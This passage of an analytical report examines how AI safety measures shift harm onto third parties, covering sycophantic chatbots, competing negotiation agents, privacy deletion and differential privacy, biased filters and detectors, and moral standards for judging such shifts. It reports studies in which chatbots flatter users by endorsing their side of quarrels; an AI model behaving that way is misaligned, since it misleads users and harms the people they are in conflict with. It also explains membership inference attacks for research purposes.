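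The assistant in these trials works for the company, which makes the company a principal, so its loss isn't displaced onto a third party. The third parties would be people like the researchers whose project the company cancels, and the study didn't measure what happened to them.

### Chatbots that side with the user in a quarrel

Many people ask chatbots about arguments with friends and relatives, and the chatbot gets only their side. Cheng and colleagues compared replies from 11 models with replies from people and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

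In the live-chat experiment described earlier, in which people discussed real conflicts, willingness to repair the relationship fell by 10%. In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who read the approving reply were 28% less willing to repair the relationship. In a third experiment, with 801 people, they were 21% less willing, whether the researchers said the reply came from an AI or a person. When participants wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute, 50% of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one.

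One reason may be that the approving version of the chatbot rarely brought up the other person's perspective. In the live chats, it did so in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disapproving version.

This behaviour is a by-product of pleasing users, whose ratings help to train the models. It isn't a protective constraint, because developers didn't design it to protect users from their friends. A friend who never gets an apology may therefore suffer an externality, but it doesn't count as displacement.

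The size of that externality is uncertain because the study had no neutral baseline. Cheng and colleagues compared the approving chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified. People who talk to no chatbot might be just as unwilling to apologise as those who received approval. If so, the difference arose because the disapproving chatbot made people more willing to apologise, and the approving one did no harm. The researchers left out a neutral version partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

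Two later studies used other baselines, and their results are more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Some consulted a chatbot first. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together with the chatbot than without it. Even a version instructed to be more agreeable didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot. However, most people feel less strongly about an investment task than about a quarrel with their sister.

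*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did look at conflicts, comparing an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one in a test with 1,099 people. After one conversation, users of the agreeable version didn't blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Longer use may have other effects. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, users of the agreeable version were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. The researchers asked only the users, so the views of their friends and families are unknown.

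Together, the experiments show that an approving chatbot is worse for the other person than a disapproving one, but not yet that it is worse than a neutral chatbot or no chatbot.

Warning users doesn't seem to help the other person either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to an agreeable chatbot about real conflicts. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but didn't make them more willing to apologise or make amends.

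### When each side has its own agent

The best argument for partisan agents is that the other side can have one too. A defence lawyer doesn't have to be fair to the prosecution, because the prosecution has its own lawyers and a judge hears both. If a phone company uses an agent to defend its prices, a customer whose agent tries to be fair to everyone will probably overpay. A partisan agent also has a simpler job. It has its user's instructions but can only guess what the other party needs, so it might do badly if it tried to look after both. Anthropic's rule for Claude in negotiations, described earlier, reflects a similar view.

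*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) points out that the duties of human agents such as lawyers and personal assistants depend on their setting, such as an adversarial legal system, and that effects on people outside the relationship also matter. The argument for partisan AI agents therefore works only where the setting provides protection similar to that of an adversarial legal system. Giving each side an agent may not be enough if one agent is much better than the other.

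In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees in an office marketplace. Anthropic ran the marketplace four times, and the agents made 186 deals in the run that counted. In two of the runs, each person was randomly given either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

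People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. The participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap items, so the price differences may not carry over to cars or rents. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that when agents bargained over consumer purchases, users with less capable agents lost money to stronger agents.

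Neither study covers a person who has no agent, but the argument is clearly weaker in that case. Google already offers a service that phones small businesses to ask about prices on a user's behalf. Suppose 50 people send agents to get a quote from the same plumber, and each call takes ten minutes. The users spend almost no time, but the plumber spends more than eight hours on the phone and may get only one or two jobs. When customers had to make the calls themselves, the time it took limited how many they made. The plumber could buy an agent to answer the phone, which would save time but add a cost that exists only because customers have agents.

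A friend who has quarrelled with the user is in a weaker position than the plumber, because the friend may not know that the user talked to a chatbot. Giving both parties an agent doesn't help anyone outside the deal. If a horse owner and a haulage company each have an agent, neither agent represents the horses, and the two might agree on a lower price by leaving out a rest stop.

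## Privacy, fairness and filtering rules that leave other groups worse off

Developers also protect people by changing a model's training data, its training method or the filters around it. These changes affect everyone who deals with the model afterwards, including groups the developers weren't thinking of. Some of the harm to those groups can come from the protection itself, but some often comes from choices the developers could have made differently.

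### Deleting exposed records

A model can reveal whose data it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, the attacker gives the model a record, such as a photo or a medical file, and uses the model's confidence to guess whether the record was in the training data. If the model was trained on records from an HIV clinic's patients, correctly guessing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The attack works best on unusual records, which models tend to memorise, so deleting the most exposed records seems like good protection.

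Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small labelled photos. They trained 200,000 models, each on a random sample of about half the photos, and measured how easily an attacker could tell whether each photo had been used in training. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed photos, trained new models on the rest and repeated the attack.

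When set to raise a false alarm on only 0.01% of the photos a model hadn't seen, the attack originally identified 1.5% of the photos in the training data. Among the 45,000 less exposed photos, it identified 0.1%. That figure should have stayed the same if deletion had no side effects, but it rose to 0.6%.

Suppose each photo were one person's record and the model had trained on all 50,000:

| People the attack identifies | Before deletion | After deletion | Change |
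|---|---|---|---|
| The 5,000 whose records the company deletes | 705 | 0 | −705 |
| The 45,000 who remain | 45 | 270 | +225 |
| Total | 750 | 270 | −480 |

The displacement rate is 225 ÷ 705, or about 0.3, though the true rate could be somewhat different because the published percentages are rounded. Deletion reduces the number of people identified, but most of those identified afterwards would have been safe if the others had stayed.

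This seems to happen because unusual records hide one another. If a data set has ten photos of oddly shaped aircraft, a model can learn something general from them, but if nine are deleted, the tenth stands out. Carlini and colleagues examined the ten photos that the deletion had exposed most, leaving out duplicates. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is certainty, the attacker's advantage on these photos rose from 0.42 to 0.80. For each photo, deleting only the 25 most influential others produced more than half of that rise. Deleting 5,000 photos at random had almost no effect, so the data set's smaller size wasn't the cause.

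A similar effect occurs in language models. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) trained models on text containing email addresses. Retraining a model without some of the addresses could lead it to reveal others, but so could adding new ones. In one setting, adding addresses raised memorisation of other addresses about 7.5 times. A person's risk therefore depends on whose data is in the training set with theirs, and it can rise or fall as that data changes.

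*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui et al., 2026) studied what happens when a company removes people's data from a trained model, as privacy laws can require. On CIFAR-10, an attack correctly identified 80.27% of the remaining photos as training data before the removal and 90.87% afterwards. The figure also rose on three other image datasets. These percentages don't count false alarms, so part of the rise could come from the attack labelling more photos of every kind as training data. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) points out that someone who requests a deletion can also compare the old model's answers with the new one's, which makes it easier to work out whose data remains.

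A company can't reasonably refuse a valid deletion request on the grounds that it might expose someone else, so some of this harm may be unavoidable. But the company can withdraw the old model and stop publishing confidence scores. Fu and colleagues found that hiding the scores made their attack less effective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, also made it less effective and gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy. A firmer guarantee requires limiting how much any one record can influence the model, which has its own drawbacks.

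### Adding noise to hide individuals

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on one person's data. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in a single record, M a training procedure with some randomness in it, and S any set of models it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

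A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding your record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. An attacker who sees the model therefore learns very little about whether you were in the data.

Developers usually make training private by changing two steps. For each example, the training program calculates a gradient, the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the model's error on that example. Private training clips every gradient to a maximum length, which limits one person's influence, and then adds random noise to their sum.

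Clipping gradients and adding noise can both hurt small groups more. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit, so a random batch of 256 examples contained only two or three 8s. Because 8s were so rare, their gradients were large, averaging about 12 at first in ordinary training, while those of the other digits were below 3. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 leaves a third of a gradient of 3 but only a twelfth of a gradient of 12. The noise is the same size for every group, so it obscures the contribution of three clipped examples much more than that of 250.

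| Training method | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% |

Accuracy on the well-represented digits fell only from 99% to 98%, so a developer who checked the overall figure could easily miss the problem. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in photos of 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and in 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African American English. They chose these proportions, so the results don't show how large the gap is in commercial products.

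The protected parties are the people whose records are in the data, including members of small groups. The third parties are people who contributed no data but whom the model later misjudges.

#### How much of the loss is unavoidable

The definition of differential privacy limits what a model can learn about a very small group. With δ = 0, applying the definition k times shows that removing k people can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(kε). For five people and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.65, so the model can't learn much specific to them. For 500 people it is e^50, which is no real restriction. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had 500 examples of the digit 8 and a much looser ε of 6.23, so this limit can't explain the drop to 77%. A more likely cause is the training method, which a developer can change.

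Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derived an upper bound on each group's error. The part due to privacy is proportional to

1 ÷ (Λ × γ × F)

where γ is the group's share of the data, F is the strength of its distinguishing features relative to the noise, and Λ reflects how much of its gradients survives clipping. Halving a group's share doubles this part of the bound, but a large group with faint features can also do badly. The result applies to a simple network with two layers. Xu and Chen also show that training a model on public data first, a common remedy, may not help if the public data differ too much from the private data.

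Newer experiments suggest that developers can avoid some of the loss. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, trained models on six data sets and found that differential privacy significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups in four. Researchers had often reused settings, such as the learning rate, that worked well for ordinary training. Choosing settings for private training narrowed the gap in three of the six sets, but not in those of faces or digits. In one of the three, on predicting re-arrest, it removed the effect of privacy on the gap. Tuning also weakens privacy somewhat, because the chosen settings can reveal a little about the data.

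*Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) compares image generators trained with and without differential privacy, and finds that a group's share of the data doesn't fully explain how much its images deteriorate. An auditor should therefore compare each group's results with those from the same model trained without differential privacy. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) proposes a separate test of whether a privacy budget is fair given the losses it imposes on each group.

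### Filters that misread a dialect

A hate-speech filter protects readers from abuse, but it can also remove harmless posts. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that several widely used training datasets linked African American English with offensiveness. Models trained on this data labeled tweets in the dialect as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets.

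The labels seem to have been part of the problem. Labellers were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when Sap and colleagues told them a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. Someone who doesn't know the dialect can mistake a greeting between friends for an insult.

Any filter will wrongly remove some posts. Suppose one removes 50 of every 1,000 harmless posts in standard English and 100 of every 1,000 in African American English. Raising the threshold for removal would spare harmless posts in both groups but let more abuse through. Having people who know the dialect correct the labels could reduce wrongful removals of African American English posts without letting more abuse through, so the gap between the groups is largely a design choice. A developer who scores a filter only on the abuse it catches will probably miss the gap, and wrongful removals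 will probably increase, based on the theorem on omitted attributes.

More recent research still finds bias against African American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The models were about 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences when the text was in African American English, and they often gave higher scores to mainstream English. A chatbot trained with such scores might steer users away from their own dialect even if no filter blocks their posts. The accuracy of filters on large platforms is harder to judge because companies seldom publish error rates by dialect.

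### AI-text detectors and honest writers

Teachers and editors use detectors to avoid mistaking AI-generated text for a person's work, but each false alarm harms an honest writer. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors in *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 human-written essays from an English proficiency test, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

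Many of these detectors measured how predictable each word was, and people writing in a second language tend to use common, predictable words. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the share flagged fell to about 12%, so students could make a false accusation less likely by having ChatGPT revise their work.

The best detectors have improved a lot since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, 2025) found that the best commercial tool tested made almost no errors on medium and long passages. The study compared types and lengths of text, so its results are weaker evidence about people writing in a second language. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a university that checks 100,000 honest essays will flag 500 of them.

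*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reviews 230 publications and institutional records on AI in scholarly publishing, and lists false positives and extra verification work among the side effects of safeguards. For example, an accused author may have to find old drafts, which an editor then has to read. Detectors will always make some mistakes, but people don't have to treat a detector's score as proof. A teacher can ask a student to explain the essay before accusing anyone.

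### A safety instruction that backfired in Japanese

Developers often give a model the same English safety instruction whatever language its users speak. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) tested this practice in groups of AI agents. Each simulation placed ten Llama 3.3 70B agents in an imaginary residential facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive, including sexually, over 15 turns. Fukui gave none, two, five, eight or all ten agents an instruction to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people. Half of the 150 runs were in Japanese and half in English.

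A program counted keywords and other markers in each conversation and combined them into a score:

score = z(private asides) + z(sexual content) − z(protective content)

Here z means that Fukui standardised each measure, and a higher score is supposed to indicate a less healthy group.

| Language | Score with no agents instructed | Score with all ten instructed | Difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g) |
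|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.27 | −1.22 | −1.84 |
| Japanese | −0.52 | 1.00 | +0.77 |

The instruction improved the score in English but worsened it in Japanese, an effect Fukui calls alignment backfire. About 89% of the protective remarks in Japanese were appeals to group harmony, compared with 41% in English. Fukui argues that such remarks keep the peace without confronting the person doing harm. In a second study of 1,174 runs in 16 languages, the instruction lowered the score in eight languages and had no significant overall effect in the other eight.

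The Japanese result is weak evidence of a general problem. When Fukui repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model, neither showed the reversal in Japanese, although the English scores fell again (not significantly for Qwen). The instruction was also always in English, so the agents in the Japanese runs might simply have handled a foreign-language instruction badly. Fukui acknowledges both limits.

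The score is also hard to interpret. In the 16-language study, the difference between the two sets of languages came entirely from private asides, and an agent that writes down more private thoughts hasn't clearly harmed anyone. In the first study, fully instructed groups refused forced intimacy 74% of the time in Japanese but only 37% in English, which is little reason to think the Japanese groups were less safe.

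The simulations involved no people, so they can't show that Japanese speakers are worse off. They are a good reason to test a safety instruction in every language a product supports. A company that found a reversal could probably avoid the harm by translating, rewriting or removing the instruction for that language, while keeping it for English.

### Levelling down

A fairness rule can make one group worse off without helping anyone. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Suppose a screening system examines two groups, each with 1,000 cases of cancer. It finds more of the cases in group A, and a new rule requires equal detection rates to protect group B:

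| Result | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 900 | 800 | – |
| Shift from B to A | 850 | 850 | 50 ÷ 50 = 1 |
| Levelling down | 800 | 800 | None, because B gains nothing |
| Levelling up | 900 | 900 | 0 |

In the second row, the system misses 50 fewer cancers in group B and 50 more in group A. In the third, it misses 100 more in group A, but group B, which the rule was meant to protect, is no safer. The rule has added harm rather than shifted it. An auditor who saw only the fall in group A's detection rate could mistake this for a shift, and one who saw only the gap between the groups would think the rule had worked.

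Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that many fairness methods level down because they aim only to close the gap between groups. They recommend setting a minimum standard for every group and improving the system for those below it. That may require better data or equipment, which the developer may not have. But even without them, the developer doesn't have to miss cancers in group A while working on the problem, so that loss is a design choice.

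Privacy protections can also level down, making groups more equal by leaving some worse off and helping none. Demelius and colleagues cite earlier work showing that very strong differential privacy can make a model fairer because its answers become more random for everyone. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) shows that developers can often even out groups' exposure to privacy attacks without levelling down. In over 90% of cases, its training method didn't increase the risk to the groups that were already better protected, and the less protected groups saw larger reductions in risk. However, the method can slightly reduce accuracy, and it doesn't remove existing accuracy gaps between groups.

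## Deciding whether a shift is acceptable

Measurement can show how much harm has moved and to whom, but not whether the shift is acceptable. Suppose the robot company brings its halt rule to a second town, where the rule prevents 10 injuries a year among customers and causes 4 among pedestrians. The injuries are equally serious, so the displacement rate is 0.4. The pedestrians are poorer than the customers, never agreed to the risk and receive no compensation. Whether the company should keep the rule depends on which moral standard one applies.

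### Total harm

Under the simplest standard, a constraint is acceptable if it prevents more harm than it causes. The halt rule reduces injuries by 6, so it passes. Economists often use a version called the Kaldor-Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still be better off, whether or not they pay. If avoiding an injury is worth $50,000 to everyone, the customers gain $500,000 and the pedestrians lose $200,000. The customers could compensate the pedestrians fully and keep $300,000.

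The best argument for this standard is that almost every safety measure hurts somebody, so forbidding all losses would rule out nearly all safety measures. If different people lose each time, most people will also gain overall across many decisions. But the same people may keep losing. Pedestrians who can't afford grocery delivery may also lose from the next rule that protects delivery customers, and if nobody actually compensates them, those who are injured still have to pay their hospital bills.

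Measuring harm by what people would pay or accept also favours the rich. Suppose a customer would pay $50,000 to avoid an injury, while a pedestrian, who has less money, would accept $20,000 to put up with one. A rule that prevented four customer injuries and caused nine pedestrian injuries would pass, because its $200,000 benefit would exceed its $180,000 cost, even though five more people would get hurt. An auditor can avoid this by assigning the same dollar value to everyone's injury.

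The figures also have to include everyone affected. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes scoring systems built on language models by their risk-adjusted deployment efficiency (RADE), which is the value a system delivers minus its running costs and the expected cost of its failures. That expected cost is the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by the loss it causes. If the loss covers only what the operator pays, such as refunds and fines, the score leaves out harm to third parties. A system can then look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate or have no legal claim.

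Abbas and colleagues have no data on how often operators leave third parties out, but it could easily happen. Suppose an injured customer costs the robot company $20,000 in refunds and claims, while an injured pedestrian costs it $1,000 on average, because few pedestrians can prove that a robot was to blame. In the company's accounts, the halt rule saves $200,000 and costs $4,000, so the displacement rate appears to be 0.02 instead of 0.4.

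### Distribution

A second standard gives more weight to harm to people who are already worse off. If a pedestrian's injury counts w times as much as a customer's, the halt rule passes if w is below 2.5, because 4 × w must be less than 10.

One reason for the extra weight is that the same injury can harm a poorer person more, since they may have no sick pay and little savings. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, which makes a dollar worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If customers earn $60,000 and pedestrians earn $20,000, losing a dollar hurts a pedestrian three times as much. With w = 3, the 4 pedestrian injuries count as 12 and the rule fails. But pain presumably hurts rich and poor alike. If half the harm to an injured customer is financial and half is pain, and a pedestrian loses the same amount of money, w is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1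 = 2. The injuries then count as 8 and the rule passes.

Some philosophers would add weight even if the injury were no worse for the pedestrian, because they think it matters more to spare people who already have less. That makes w even harder to settle, and the main objection to this standard is that nobody has a neutral way to choose w. The standard can also approve a rule that increases the total number of injuries. If the customers were poorer and their injuries had a weight of 3, preventing 10 of those injuries would justify causing up to 29 among richer pedestrians.

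Another objection is that governments can help the poor more efficiently through taxes and benefits than by adjusting every safety rule. This holds only if a government provides that help, and even then money can't undo a permanent injury.

### Rights

Under the third standard, protecting one person doesn't justify harming another who hasn't consented. McMahan (1994), in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, describes a strong moral presumption against causing harm, even when someone is bound to suffer and shifting the harm would reduce the total. He derives it from the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, since shifting a harm normally means doing harm to the new victim. The halt rule fails this standard because the company would injure four people to protect others.

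The standard explains a judgement that is hard to explain by total harm. In a case made famous by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person and transplanting the organs. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong, even though it would save a net four lives.

Taken strictly, however, the standard forbids too much, because even an ambulance puts pedestrians at some risk. Keating (2019) describes a debate between people who give safety absolute priority and people who trade it off against every other good. Abbas and colleagues take a position in between. They set a default cap on the probability of harm to people who did not accept the risk, instead of weighing that harm against benefits. A risk below the cap is permissible, but no benefit to users can justify exceeding it.

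Abbas and colleagues also want such caps to hold within each affected group. Suppose the second town has a million residents and the cap is 10 added injuries per million people a year. Four added injuries a year would be well under the cap for the town as a whole. But if all four occur among the 20,000 people who live on narrow streets, the rate in that group is 200 per million. They argue that the operator shouldn't set the cap alone, because it has an interest in a high one.

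*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* presents a harder problem for the rights standard. ("Deontology" here means the view that some acts are wrong even if they reduce total harm.) In the essay's example, three people are shut in suitcases, two on a railway track and one on a footbridge above it, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would stop a train and save the two below. All three would rationally vote for the push because it cuts each person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, but it still means killing someone.

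The argument gives little support to the robot company, because the pedestrians know which group they are in. Suppose there are 1,000 customers and 1,000 pedestrians, and the halt rule lowers the customers' risk from 2% to 1% and raises the pedestrians' from 1% to 1.4%. Someone with an equal chance of being either would see their risk fall from 1.5% to 1.2% and should vote for the rule, but the actual pedestrians should vote against it. The company would have a much better case if most people in town were customers on some days and pedestrians on others.

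### Ducking and shielding

Some ways of avoiding harm seem acceptable even though someone else suffers it without consenting. Christopher Boorse and Roy Sorensen collected examples in *Ducking Harm* (1988), several of which are quoted by Katz (1994), in *Proximate Cause in Michael Moore's Act and Crime*:

| Threat | Ducking | Shielding |
|---|---|---|
| A bear chases two campers | Alex outruns Bruce | Alex ties Bruce's ankles |
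| A gunman shoots at Angela in a cinema queue | Angela leaps aside and the bullet kills Brenda, who is behind her | Angela pulls Brenda in front of her |
| Hijackers plan to kill Americans, whom they identify by the seals on their briefcases | Alison covers her seal and the hijackers shoot the next American | Alison swaps briefcases with a French novelist, whom the hijackers shoot |

In every case someone else dies, and the survivor may know this beforehand. Most people still think ducking is acceptable but shielding is not. Katz also cites a television detective who suggested leaving a large dog bowl marked "Killer" outside the door so that a burglar will choose the flat opposite. This is the diversion effect that Shavell described for bars on windows.

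#### Proposed explanations

McMahan's explanation is that ducking usually allows harm rather than doing it. Angela's body would protect Brenda if Angela stayed where she was, so by leaping aside Angela only declines to save her. He makes exceptions for people who are to blame for the threat or who intend it to hit someone else. Alison's case fits this explanation less well, because covering the seal changes whom the hijackers choose, which looks more like doing harm to the next victim.

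Critics also doubt that the difference between doing and allowing matters morally. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who, for the same reason, watches his cousin drown. The two men seem equally bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Warren Quinn replied that the distinction is mainly about what can justify an act, not about every kind of moral judgement. Frances Kamm argued that a factor can matter in one context but not another.

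Another explanation is that shielding uses the victim. Angela needs Brenda's body to stop the bullet if she shields herself, but leaping aside would keep her just as safe with nobody behind her. The bear case is a counterexample. Alex needs Bruce to be there, because he survives only if the bear catches Bruce instead, yet few people would blame Alex for running.

A third explanation distinguishes redirecting an existing threat from creating a new one. In another of Thomson's cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and its driver can turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people think the driver may turn it. Unlike the transplant surgeon, the driver doesn't create a new threat. McMahan thinks the presumption against redirecting a threat is generally weaker than the presumption against creating one, and can sometimes be overridden if redirecting reduces the total harm.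 But Alison's briefcase swap also redirects an existing threat, and it seems as bad as using the novelist as a shield.

Thomson came to doubt the usual judgement that a bystander may turn the trolley by throwing a switch. Haslett (2011) reports in *Boulders and Trolleys* that she argued in 2008 that the bystander may not, because people shouldn't do good deeds at someone else's expense. Haslett disagrees and explains both puzzles by an exception, which he calls "fair competition", to the duty not to harm others. On such a view, outrunning Bruce could be fair and tying his ankles could be cheating. The idea is less convincing if one side can't compete, as when only richer people can afford the protection.

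#### Applying the distinction to AI systems

The bank that installs software to detect cloned voices is close to ducking. It didn't create the fraudsters, and they decide for themselves to attack another bank's customers. Someone might still object that the first victim of a wrong should bear the harm instead of passing it to another innocent person. *On the Morality of Killing Human Shields* (2026) rejects that argument in the case of war, but whether the argument holds for fraud is debatable.

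The halt rule is harder to defend as ducking, because the danger to customers comes from the company's own robots and the rule creates a new obstacle for pedestrians. The company is like Thomson's driver, except that it can withdraw its robots until it has a better rule, while the driver can't stop the trolley. The company also has months to look for a better rule, while Angela has a fraction of a second.

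Katz also concludes from these cases that people can sometimes reach a forbidden result by a permitted route. He imagines a doctor who may not disconnect a patient with poor prospects to give the life-support machine to someone else. The doctor therefore buys machines that need regular servicing. Each time one comes back, the doctor may ask again which patient would benefit most. Similarly, a company could choose a design because it makes a shift look like ducking, so an auditor should compare the effects on third parties as well as how they come about.

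### Role duties

Lawyers and doctors put their own clients and patients first, and most people accept this within limits. Charles Fried defended the practice in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), which describes a lawyer as a "special purpose friend". Kennedy (2025), in a tribute to Fried, quotes his claim that "we are entitled to reserve a portion of our concern" and give it to whom we choose. People may help a friend without first checking whether a stranger needs help more. A practical argument for partiality is that people facing a complicated legal system need someone on their side, and would confide less in a lawyer who weighed their secrets against everyone else's interests.

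The usual objection to Fried's comparison of a lawyer to a friend is that a lawyer is paid. Condlin calls this account "Friend as Hired Gun" in *What's Love Got To Do With It?*. A friend helps out of affection, but many lawyers help whoever can afford them, so people with more money get more partiality. The robot company likewise puts its customers first because they pay, which is a poor reason to injure people who can't pay.

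Fried also set limits. He thought a lawyer could use the legal system's rules to a client's advantage, but couldn't personally wrong someone, for example by lying. Haslett similarly holds that the general duty not to harm people takes priority over duties that come with a role, so the transplant surgeon can't use her duty to her patients as a defence. But he thinks a parent at the trolley switch would have to divert the trolley if a daughter were among the five. On this view, a role can make a permitted shift obligatory but can't make a forbidden one acceptable.

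The contractor in Anthropic's constitution works within similar limits, serving clients but following the safety codes that protect others. Under these limits, the robot company could spend its safety budget on customers instead of on better street lighting, but it probably could not prevent injuries to customers by causing injuries to pedestrians. Putting customers first would be much easier to defend if the halt rule only made pedestrians wait ten seconds.

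### Coase and the question of entitlement

Removing the halt rule would spare 4 pedestrians but injure 10 customers. Pedestrians therefore can't fairly call its removal harmless, even though the company appears to be harming them now. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objects to describing such problems as one side harming the other. In one of his examples, a confectioner's noisy machinery disturbs a doctor next door. Stopping the noise helps the doctor but harms the confectioner, so Coase asks which of them should be allowed to harm the other. He answers that the more serious harm should be avoided.

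Coase also argues that if bargaining costs nothing, the law affects who pays but not how people use resources. Suppose a cattle-raiser has two steers, and a third would destroy $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping the third steer costs $3 in compensation. If not, the farmer would pay up to $3 to keep it away, so the cattle-raiser gives up that money by keeping it. Either way, the third steer is worth keeping only if it earns more than $3. Liability makes the farmer richer and the cattle-raiser poorer, but it doesn't change the size of the herd.

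Pedestrians can't bargain like this, because they would have to find one another, predict which of them a parked robot would force into the road, and agree on a price with the company. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* notes that economists were most attracted to the early sections of Coase's article, which assume that bargaining costs nothing, although Coase went on to discuss what happens when it is costly. When bargaining is costly, whichever rule the company picks will probably stay in force.

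The main reply to Coase is that the fact that both sides can lose doesn't settle who is entitled to what. Stopping a burglar leaves him worse off, but nobody thinks he has a claim to the loot. Thomson considers a person, A, who freely and knowingly injures himself, and another, B, who had no part in it. In a passage quoted in *Causation and Liability*, she finds nothing about B that "marks his pockets as open to A". The robots' customers didn't crush their own hands on purpose, but the pedestrians, like B, had no part in the injuries. The customers also chose to use the robots and benefit from them, which gives the pedestrians the better claim not to bear the burden. A city could still decide that robots have some right to use the pavement.

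### Comparing the verdicts

| Standard | Verdict on the halt rule | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | Acceptable, because there are 6 fewer injuries | A pedestrian's injury is on average more than 2.5 times as serious as a customer's |
| Distribution | Acceptable only if w is below 2.5 | With w at 3, pedestrians get sick pay and free treatment, which brings w below 2.5 |
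| Rights | Unacceptable | The pedestrians freely consent, or the added risk in every group is under an independently set cap |
| Role duties | Probably unacceptable | The rule makes pedestrians wait but doesn't injure them |

Compensating the injured pedestrians wouldn't change the judgment about total harm, but it would make the rule more acceptable under the distribution standard by reducing the financial damage to poorer people. It would only partly answer the rights objection, because paying someone after an injury isn't the same as getting their consent beforehand.

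An auditor can't remove these disagreements by calculating more precisely. Abbas and colleagues warn that a good RADE score shows only that someone has written down the assumptions about a harm, not that the harm is acceptable. An audit should therefore state which standard it used, who chose it and what the verdict would have been under the others.

The standards sometimes agree when another option is available. Suppose a different rule would prevent 9 customer injuries and cause no pedestrian injuries. Coase points out that such problems need examining at the margin as well as in total. Compared with this alternative, the halt rule prevents one more customer injury but causes four more pedestrian injuries, so the displacement rate for that last injury is 4. The alternative is better for total harm, distribution and rights, and the company's duty to its customers is hardly a good reason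 to injure four strangers to spare one customer.

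## Changing the constraint so that third parties count

The robot company can compare a few alternatives to its halt rule and pick one that spares pedestrians. But when an AI agent chooses its own actions, the developer can't list every alternative in advance, and a developer that bears none of the harm has little reason to look for one that spares third parties. Some remedies change what the system is trained to achieve, while others change what its developer pays or the environment the system works in.

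### Considerate agents

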